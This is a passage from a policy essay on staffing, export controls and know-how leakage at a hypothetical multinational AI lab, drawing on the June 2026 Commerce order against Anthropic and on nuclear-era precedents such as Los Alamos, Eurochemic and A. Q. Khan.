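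The arms regulations are stricter. The government's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, and the regulations take account of every citizenship a person has ever held. The government could therefore still deny a licence for an engineer who was born a Chinese citizen and later became Canadian.

It is unclear how much of this applies to AI training. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have put some model weights on the export control list, but the government never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule published in November, formally rescinded it. Much training know-how is probably uncontrolled as well, unless it is needed for something that is on the list.

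Export controls can apply to a model's answers even if they do not apply to the model itself. Someone testing whether a model can help build a chemical weapon might receive restricted information just by reading the reply. The lab may not know in advance whether a reply will fall under the arms regulations. Just Security suggests that labs may need to keep Chinese nationals out of such tests, without denying them access to models generally.

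Employers usually manage these rules through a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation in a plan. Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used such plans for decades. A good plan limits access mostly by role, and by nationality only for the few tasks where the law requires it. If labs graded vetting in the same way, most foreign staff could work normally.

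### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was especially good at finding security flaws in software, and Fable 5 had safeguards to prevent the public from using those abilities for attacks. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive reported this to the government. An administration official told Axios (2026), in *Scoop*, that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

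At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring the company to get a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees. The company could not quickly separate its foreign customers from its American ones, so it turned both models off for all customers, and its foreign staff lost access too.

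Anthropic argued that the bypass exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Outsiders could not easily judge the danger because the government did not publish its evidence.

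The bypass had no obvious connection to Anthropic's foreign staff, but Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI that the president issued in early June.

The restrictions ended in two steps:

- On 26 June Lutnick let approved partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that this letter did not cover Fable 5. For four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could lawfully use the model with the stronger hacking abilities but not the one with more safeguards.
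- On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which expressly included deemed exports. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described the talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review argues that someone who types a question into a model never sees its weights or code, so the company has not released the technology to that person. Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's authority plausible, and clearest for the weights. The order was therefore easiest to defend when applied to foreign employees who handled the weights, who might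 include researchers needed to fix the model.

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* was probably too pessimistic when it warned that applying the same rule to every company might make it illegal to develop frontier models at all, because so many of the companies' staff are foreign. The government exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction within two weeks, but it could issue another such order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the letter had not needed review by other departments. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models.

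### The same order at a joint lab

Suppose the 1,000-person lab from the earlier UN staffing example were in the United States. The United States would fill about 346 of the posts, and the other nine members would fill the remaining 654. International officials in the United States usually hold a special visa instead of a green card, so nearly all of those 654 would count as foreign persons.

An order like the one in June would bar about two thirds of the staff from the lab's own model on the day it arrived. The lab would have to apply for up to 654 individual licences. If the lab also required two people to open the weights, and paired authorised staff at random, only about 12% of pairs would be two Americans. Work on the weights would nearly stop until the lab reorganised its teams.

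The legal definition of a foreign person also includes international organisations. Under Forethought's plan, an American contractor could therefore need a licence to hand a model to the organisation that paid for it. Sending the weights to a data centre in another member state would be an export, and sending them on to a third country would also need a licence. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, so the order could stop it from moving a new model to them.

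Forethought's voting rules would stop the United States from taking major decisions alone, but Washington could get around them by issuing an export order. Other members should therefore insist on an exemption from American export licensing, both in the founding agreement and in US law. The 1946 convention on the UN's privileges is a useful precedent because it exempts the organisation from export restrictions on articles for its official use. Its drafters presumably had goods such as office supplies in mind, so a lab's agreement should explicitly name weights, code and training know-how.

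Even a treaty would not be completely secure, because Congress can override it in American law by passing a later act. A second site outside the United States, with staff who could continue the work without American help, would give the other members more protection. It would also give them another place to learn the methods, which the US government might consider the bigger risk.

### The cost to research

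Richard Feynman described in a lecture how secrecy slowed work at Los Alamos. He supervised young technicians who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, he recalled, they solved nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. That would be a ninefold increase in speed. He told the story thirty years later, and the group had also improved its methods, so the figure should not be taken too literally.

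In a less dramatic example, Fakley credits the British scientists with offering respected second opinions in a closed community. Strict compartmentalization would have made this harder, although Groves thought the Americans could have managed without the British.

Los Alamos produced a working bomb in 27 months behind guarded fences. Oppenheimer had persuaded Groves to let scientists talk fairly freely inside, so this is good evidence that research can succeed behind a strict perimeter, but weaker evidence that it can succeed when staff are also strictly compartmented. The same freedom helped the Soviet spies Fuchs and Hall learn as much as they did.

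Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many frontier AI developers may already have most of the level 1 and 2 measures, which impose little burden, and that defence contractors already work under rules similar to level 3. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that other Chinese companies have followed DeepSeek in asking leading engineers to hand over their passports. These companies have continued to do research, but this doesn't show how many good people refused to join.

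The June order is a weak test, because it affected two finished models for less than three weeks. The experts in RAND's study did not settle the question either. They generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the SL5 Task Force, describes a possible compromise. The group wants American labs to prepare for the highest security level so that they can adopt it within three to six months of deciding to. A multinational lab could do the same with its buildings and computer systems. It would be harder with staff, who might reasonably object to travel bans and on-site housing introduced a year after they joined.

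### Access for four roles

The table applies these limits to a hypothetical upper-tier project in the United States, protected at about level 4. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large dataset.

| | Pretraining researcher | Evaluator | Data-centre engineer | Member-state liaison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can reach | Code and results in one compartment, plus summary results from others | Unreleased models, through a logged interface | Machines, networks and power systems | Agreed reports and briefings |
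| Cannot reach | Raw weights and other compartments' code | Weights and training code | Readable weights or code | Weights, code and unreleased models |
| Main safeguard | An AI assistant confined to the same compartment | Extra vetting, with separate teams for weapons tests | A second person present near the weight servers | The same written report for every member |
| Could take home | Deep knowledge of one part of training | What the model can do and where it fails | The size, layout and weak points of the computing system | Whatever the lab has agreed to share |
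| If a foreign person, under an order like June's | Loses the new model but may keep working on earlier experiments | Cannot do the job | Can probably keep working if encryption hides the weights | Keeps reports, but perhaps not examples of the model's answers |

The evaluator has the most contact with the model but learns little about how to train it. A member that wants to know whether the lab is building something dangerous should therefore ask for places on the evaluation team, which the lab could grant without revealing its training methods.

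The pretraining researcher never touches the weights, but she would take home more useful knowledge than the other three. Of the controls in her column, only the limit on how many compartments she can work in does much to reduce what she learns. The lab should record her moves between teams, because a researcher who changes compartment every year for five years could leave knowing all five.

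## How training know-how returns to member states

Access limits affect what an engineer learns at a multinational lab, but not how she uses that knowledge after she goes home. Her government could gain the lab's training know-how in four main ways, and could use several at once.

| Channel | How it works | What it carries best | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed sharing | The lab gives members reports, code or training courses | Written methods, plus practical skill if the courses are good | The lab's governing board |
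| Lawful return | Staff go home and use what they learned in their next jobs | Tacit knowledge | Mostly the engineer and her new employer |
| Questioning by the home government | Officials ask their nationals about the work, during the posting or afterwards | Answers to specific questions, such as which approaches have failed | Mostly the home government |
| Theft | Someone copies files, plants a bug or pays an insider | Weights, code and documents | The thief, unless the lab's security stops them |

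These channels overlap. A returned engineer can lawfully give a talk at her old institute about how to organise a large training run, but if a ministry official in the audience starts asking about one particular run at the lab, the talk has turned into questioning. Every employee who goes home takes some know-how, so over the years lawful return may well transfer more of it than theft, which gets the most attention.

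### Why practical skill travels with people

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi compared tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle in their 1995 paper *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Most people can ride, but few could explain how, and nobody teaches a child to ride by giving them a long list of instructions.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers, who relied heavily on judgement even though they had very fast computers and programs of up to a million lines. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that a new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write a classified textbook but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

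These designers had a reason to stress their own judgement. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the case for testing would have been weaker if software could replace experience. MacKenzie acknowledges this, but notes that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge.

Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iran's uranium centrifuges kept destroying themselves. Engineers eventually discovered that technicians were assembling the machines with bare hands, and a drop of sweat was enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute. The solution was to wear fabric gloves. Anyone who had worked in a successful centrifuge plant could probably have told them this at the start.

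Iran solved the problem without such a person, though it lost some centrifuges and probably a few weeks. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme and makes it more expensive but is unlikely to stop it.

Nuclear programmes provide the best historical evidence, because historians know a fair amount about who moved and what they had worked on.

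| Home state or group | Who moved | What they had learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The British team at Los Alamos | Most of the plutonium bomb's design, but little about plutonium metal | A bomb test in 1952 |
| France | Scientists from the Montreal laboratory | Reactors and plutonium chemistry | A reactor in 1948 and a bomb test in 1960 |
| China | Physicists from the Dubna institute | Basic physics and the running of large experiments | A bomb test in 1964 |
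| Members of Eurochemic | Engineers from across Western Europe | How to run a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel | National plants in some countries and nothing in others |
| Pakistan | A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist | Dutch and German centrifuge designs | Enriched uranium by the early 1980s and bomb tests in 1998 |

### Britain's own bomb

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended Britain's access to American bomb research. British scientists could no longer read even the reports they had written, according to Piccolo's *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (2023). The last of them left Los Alamos in April 1947.

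Back in Britain, members of the team helped to write, from memory, a manual for copying the plutonium bomb. They could list its parts and explain how it worked, but their knowledge had large gaps. MacKenzie describes their grasp of plutonium metallurgy as "sketchy", and none of them knew how to make a crucible that would hold molten plutonium without reacting with it. The American bar on British staff in the plutonium groups seems to have worked, at least for a few years.

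The British also had to repeat experiments, because the detailed results were still in New Mexico. They changed the bomb's design twice. They never found a way to stop the explosive lenses shrinking unevenly in their moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 planners expected a post-war atomic research centre to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the bomb.

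Britain had scientists who had returned from Los Alamos, but it took five years to build its bomb, about a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had documents from Klaus Fuchs but nobody who had worked there. This doesn't show that the returning scientists' experience was useless, because Stalin gave his bomb enormous priority, while the British team had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so MacKenzie warns against treating these durations as a measure of how hard a bomb is to design.

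Britain would very probably have built a bomb without its Los Alamos veterans, since two physicists in Birmingham had worked out the basic idea in 1940. But Brown writes that Britain's own wartime project made hardly any progress, and that the minister in charge thought it impossible to build the necessary plants during the war. The veterans perhaps saved a few years. When Britain and the United States resumed cooperation in 1958, Fakley reports, they found that their weapons technology had developed along very similar lines. The break in cooperation had therefore delayed Britain but had not kept it permanently behind.

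### The French scientists from Montreal

Five French scientists worked on the Allied project, mostly at the Montreal laboratory. One of them, the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt, first spent nearly four months in Chicago, where American scientists were learning to extract plutonium. He recalled in an IAEA journal that his hosts promised to open every door to him because he represented the British team.

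Goldschmidt took his new knowledge and a few micrograms of plutonium to Canada. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys* describes research by Delime that attributes his posting to Louis Rapkine, who organised the Free French scientific mission. Earlier writers had treated the posting as a lucky accident. If Delime is right, Goldschmidt was an early example of someone whose own side placed him in a joint project to learn.

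French scientists informed their government-in-waiting without being asked. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, the physicist Pierre Auger warned General de Gaulle that the Americans were rapidly developing a bomb.

In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt*, Goldschmidt recalled General Groves's fear that he and four other scientists would take their knowledge home to France, which might soon have a Communist leader. In late 1944 Hans Halban, another of the five, met his former chief Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Communist, in Paris. Halban said they had discussed patents, but Groves suspected that he had given away secrets. Halban then could not work or leave North America for a year, in effect a compulsory cooling-off period.

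Others, including Lew Kowarski, went home sooner. Kowarski had led the work on Canada's first reactor, which started up in September 1945. In *Lew Kowarski's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), he said he had spent the war "on a mission" for France and so felt he had to return. He then supervised the first French reactor, while Goldschmidt led the French work on extracting plutonium.

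Joliot-Curie's group had found evidence in 1939 that a chain reaction was possible, so France would probably have built a reactor without the returning scientists, though perhaps a few years later. They probably had much less effect on the date of the French bomb, because none of them had designed weapons and the French government did not commit to building a bomb until 1954.

### Chinese physicists at Dubna

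The institute at Dubna was the Communist countries' nearest equivalent to CERN. The Soviet Union, China and their allies founded it in 1956 for basic physics. China paid a fifth of the budget and sent more than 100 scientists before it withdrew in 1965.

Wang Ganchang became a deputy director at Dubna and led a team that discovered a new antiparticle. He went home in 1960 and joined China's bomb programme the next year, taking charge of experiments with explosives. Zhou Guangzhao, a younger theorist, volunteered for bomb work while still at Dubna. He showed that a figure from Soviet advisers, which Chinese calculations had repeatedly contradicted, was physically impossible.

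Neither man had learned to design bombs at Dubna. They brought home experience of difficult research, which was useful for weapons work even though that was not the institute's purpose. An AI lab could likewise keep its own secrets and still train the people who would later run a member state's military AI programme.

Soviet weapons designers sent to China were careful about what they said. According to MacKenzie, their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". But when the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, the designers shredded their papers so poorly that the Chinese could still read useful data on them.

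China would almost certainly have built a bomb without Dubna. Wang had earned his doctorate in Berlin, and several other leaders of the programme had studied in the West. The Soviet Union also helped much more directly, by training thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers and supplying a reactor and design data for a uranium plant. Dubna may have brought the bomb forward by months, but probably not by years.

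### Eurochemic

Eurochemic, a joint company that Western European countries agreed to set up in 1957, is the clearest precedent for deliberately sharing know-how. It built a plant at Mol in Belgium to reprocess used nuclear fuel, which means separating the plutonium and uranium from the waste. Training members' staff was one of the company's official aims. Much of the basic chemistry was already public, so engineers went to Mol mainly to learn how to design, run and repair a highly radioactive plant.

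Some members benefited more than others. West Germany and Italy opened their own small plants around 1970 and could draw on what their engineers had learned at Mol. Portugal and Denmark had no reprocessing industry for their engineers to return to. France already had a plant and supplied much of Eurochemic's design, so it contributed more know-how than it gained.

West Germany would probably have built its plant anyway, given its large chemical industry, though perhaps later and with more mistakes. Smaller members could hardly have gained the same experience alone, but most never used it on an industrial scale.

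Eurochemic also came to compete with its members. By the early 1970s Europe had more reprocessing capacity than it needed, and the Mol plant stopped reprocessing in 1974, after only eight years. An AI lab that trained its members well could have the same problem, because a government with its own strong programme may see little reason to keep paying for a joint one.

### A. Q. Khan

Abdul Qadeer Khan joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam in 1972. The firm was a contractor for Urenco, through which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany jointly enriched uranium. The Dutch authorities cleared Khan after a fairly superficial check. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Urenco's Dutch plant, translating secret German centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan in December 1975, supposedly on holiday, and did not come back.

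Khan took home copied designs, three years of experience and a good idea of which European companies sold the parts. He probably made more difference to his country's programme than any other scientist described here, because he had both the stolen designs and the practical knowledge to use them.

Pakistan decided in 1972 to seek a bomb, and its atomic energy commission was working on enrichment before Khan returned. Pakistan had also agreed to buy a French reprocessing plant, but France backed out. Without Khan, Pakistan would probably have taken several more years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

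Even with such help, copying was slow. American officials said that China also gave Pakistan a tested bomb design, which took the Pakistanis several years to master. MacKenzie quotes one official as saying that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

Khan's case also shows how little a court can do after someone has left. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because officials had not served the summons properly.

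### Why governments recruit their own nationals

Carrigan found that countries with successful nuclear programmes usually sent some of their own scientists abroad to train in the early years and then brought them home. South Africa, for example, trained five of its laboratory heads at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Carrigan also found that these countries almost never recruited foreigners for important work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its unemployed weapons scientists would move to countries such as Libya and North Korea, but that exodus never happened.

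This supports the idea that a member state will gain most from a lab that employs its citizens. But Carrigan looked mainly at countries whose programmes succeeded. Countries that failed may have sent just as many students abroad, in which case training explains less of the success than it seems to. There are also exceptions. Dennis notes that Iran apparently brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators.

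Western controls focused mostly on scientists leaving Russia. Carrigan points out that Russia was meanwhile training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it tracked which rivals were hiring its staff but ignored what its own secondees planned to do next.

### The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan

US prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room at OpenAI, where he had worked since 2025. He has not been convicted of any crime, and the account that follows is largely allegation.

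*FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a room executives often used for confidential meetings. The FBI alleges that Alfozan, the accused employee, went back to check on the device on 5 October. It arrested him four days later. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

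ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. This person allegedly told him about a new Saudi AI project, urged him to join it and wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly agreed, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) adds that he allegedly uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones.

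The lawyer for an arrested OpenAI engineer called the allegations against him "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said in October that it had no indication the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Judge Alex Tse first ordered Alfozan held without bail as a flight risk, but on 24 November approved his release on a $1 million bond. He was to wear an ankle monitor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. The defence argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was complete.

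Whatever the outcome, the recorder and the messages raise separate issues. Secretly recording a company's meetings would be a crime if proved. Inviting a citizen to come home and work on AI is normally lawful, and many governments do it. A multinational lab's member states would presumably make such offers all the time. If the lab's security staff treated every offer as a sign of spying, they would spend most of their time investigating innocent people.

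### How much a cooling-off period would protect

A lab could pay departing staff to stay out of AI work for a while, so that their knowledge would be older when they used it. Suppose a member's national programme is 24 months behind the lab and otherwise improves at the same pace. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, the rate used earlier, the programme needs eight times as much as the lab for the same result.

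An engineer then goes home and starts work *d* months after leaving the lab. She knows about 24 − *d* months of progress that the programme lacks, and passes on a share *f* of it. The programme now needs this many times the lab's computing power:

2^((24 − *f*(24 − *d*))/8)

| Time before she starts | If all the know-how transfers | If half transfers | If a fifth transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 1 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
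| 8 months | 2 | 4 | 6.1 |
| 16 months | 4 | 5.7 | 7 |
| 24 months | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the lab spent $1 billion on computing power for a model, the programme would need $8 billion without her. If she brought everything she knew, it would need $2 billion after an eight-month wait and $4 billion after sixteen months. A cooling-off period would therefore make a large difference if one person could really carry all the know-how.

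If she passed on only a fifth of the know-how, an eight-month wait would raise the computing power the programme needs from 5.3 to 6.1 times the lab's. The lab would be paying her to stay at home during those months for a fairly small benefit.

One person could not realistically bring home all of a lab's training know-how. The first plans for Los Alamos called for about forty people, but its technical staff reached around 3,000 in less than three years because the practical problems were too varied for a small group. The nineteen British scientists there worked in many different teams and still went home with large gaps in their knowledge. An AI engineer who had worked in one compartment would have even larger gaps.

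AI know-how may be easier to transfer than nuclear weapons know-how. A national programme could test an engineer's suggestion on a small model within days, whereas bomb designers had to cast explosives, machine plutonium and wait for a test. The most valuable ideas in AI have also been few and fairly simple to explain. One junior engineer might pass on less than a fifth of a lab's training know-how, but a dozen returnees from different teams might pass on well over half.

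A lab of 1,000 people with 200 upper-tier posts and the IAEA's rate of turnover would lose about 29 upper-tier staff each year. Paying them for eight months at €500,000 a year each would cost a modest sum, about €9.5 million. Paying all 140 people who leave each year would cost about €47 million, or roughly 9% of the staff budget, and would bring little benefit where the work was not secret.

AI companies already use cooling-off periods. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was paying some departing staff in Britain for up to a year to keep them from joining competitors. California generally doesn't enforce such bans, so a lab there would need an exemption in its founding agreement. Engineers would reasonably worry about falling behind, and some might refuse the job. A cooling-off period also doesn't stop an official from questioning an engineer over dinner before the period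 ends.

### When AI does more of the research

As AI systems take over more of the research, departing staff may have less useful knowledge to take with them. If an AI system chooses the experiments, writes the code and works out why a training run failed, the people supervising it might never learn the details.

Dennis describes a similar change in biology. The polymerase chain reaction, a common method of copying DNA, once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. If the skill of training models moved into AI systems in the same way, an engineer might go home knowing mainly how to use a system her country did not have.

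If the lab's model could do an AI researcher's work, its weights would be even more valuable, because a thief who copied them could use the model for research. The lab's security would then depend more on protecting the weights and less on cooling-off periods.

An engineer's hints could also become more valuable. If she mentions only that a certain method works at large scale, a programme with AI systems that are good at research could have them work out the rest, without the years of practice that human engineers might need. Later builders of the atomic bomb had a comparable advantage over the first ones just from knowing that a bomb was possible.

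Equipment that replaces skill may still need skilled people to run it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq bought specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras for its bomb programme, but MacKenzie and Spinardi note that it still needed time to learn to use them. Similarly, an engineer who knew how to direct a thousand AI systems doing research, and when to distrust their results, might be as valuable to her government as one who knew how to train a model by hand.

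Faster research would make a departing engineer's knowledge go out of date sooner. If better methods halved the computing power needed for the same result every eight months, an engineer who waited eight months before passing on everything she knew would leave her country needing twice the lab's computing power. If the halving took only four months, her country would need four times as much. It would therefore make sense for the lab's board to review the length of the cooling-off period about once a year, rather than have a treaty fix it permanently.

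### Ways to control the flow

The length of postings affects how many people return home each year and how much each has learned. A lab of 1,000 people on three-year postings would send home about 330 a year, compared with roughly 140 on seven-year postings. The shorter postings would suit members that joined to train their engineers. Postings of a few months would suit hardly anyone, because visitors would see secrets without staying long enough to learn much practical skill.

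Rotation between teams makes an engineer more useful to her home country and therefore a bigger security risk. The lab could let her change jobs within one compartment, then move her to lower-tier work for the last eight months of her posting. This would work much like a cooling-off period, except that she would still be doing useful work for the lab. But she would also still talk to her old colleagues at lunch, so her knowledge might not go out of date as quickly as intended.

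Exit rules should concentrate on what the lab can check. When a staff member leaves, the lab can collect her devices, review what she has copied recently and give her a written list of subjects she may not discuss. Each item should have an expiry date, since nobody could obey a permanent ban on using tacit knowledge.

The founding agreement could also forbid governments from questioning returning staff about subjects on that list. The lab would rarely know if a government broke this rule, but an engineer who didn't want to answer could cite it and report officials who kept asking.

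Career posts would reduce the flow of know-how back to member states more than anything else, and they make most sense for the few staff who understand a whole training run. But a small country might permanently lose its best engineers to the lab while still paying its subscription, so its government would probably want to limit how many of its citizens the lab could keep.

The opposite approach is planned release, in which the lab would give every member its methods after a fixed delay, through documents and practical courses like the training at Eurochemic. On the figures above, a member that received and absorbed everything after 12 months would need about 2.8 times the lab's computing power instead of eight times, even if none of its citizens worked there. Members would then have less reason to question their staff or steal the methods, and a cooling-off period longer than the release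 delay would be pointless.

Documents would help much less without courses. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American bomb, but their leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that they still had to repeat "all the same calculations and experiments". He had an interest in crediting his own team, but MacKenzie's account of the British programme supports the same conclusion.

Planned release carries a serious security risk, because outside spies could steal the lab's methods from any of the ten governments holding copies, as well as from the lab itself. The lab also could not take back a method that later proved dangerous. The board would need the power to delay particular releases, but members with little access to the lab would suspect it of using that power to protect the member that pays the most.

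### A leak or a fair share

Members that see returning know-how as their fair share can argue that they paid for it, and that the lab would struggle to recruit if a posting there ended an engineer's career at home. They can also cite Britain, which gave the United States important early ideas about the atomic bomb, was then shut out, and spent years repeating work its own scientists had helped to do. An excluded partner may likewise repeat the lab's AI work elsewhere, with less regard for any safety rules the members have agreed on.

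Members that see the return of know-how as a leak can reply that each transfer makes the next one possible. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme, and China reportedly helped Pakistan's. A. Q. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, none of which had any link to the Dutch firm that hired him. An AI lab might trust all ten of its members and still have good reason to worry about which countries they will be allied with in fifteen years.

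Both sides have a point, and the answer depends partly on what members are allowed to do at home. A CERN for AI would exist partly to strengthen national research, so members would have little reason to complain if an engineer went home and used what she had learned. Forethought's plan restricts model training outside the project, so if a member pressed for its engineers to learn how to train the largest models, the others would have reason to question its motives.
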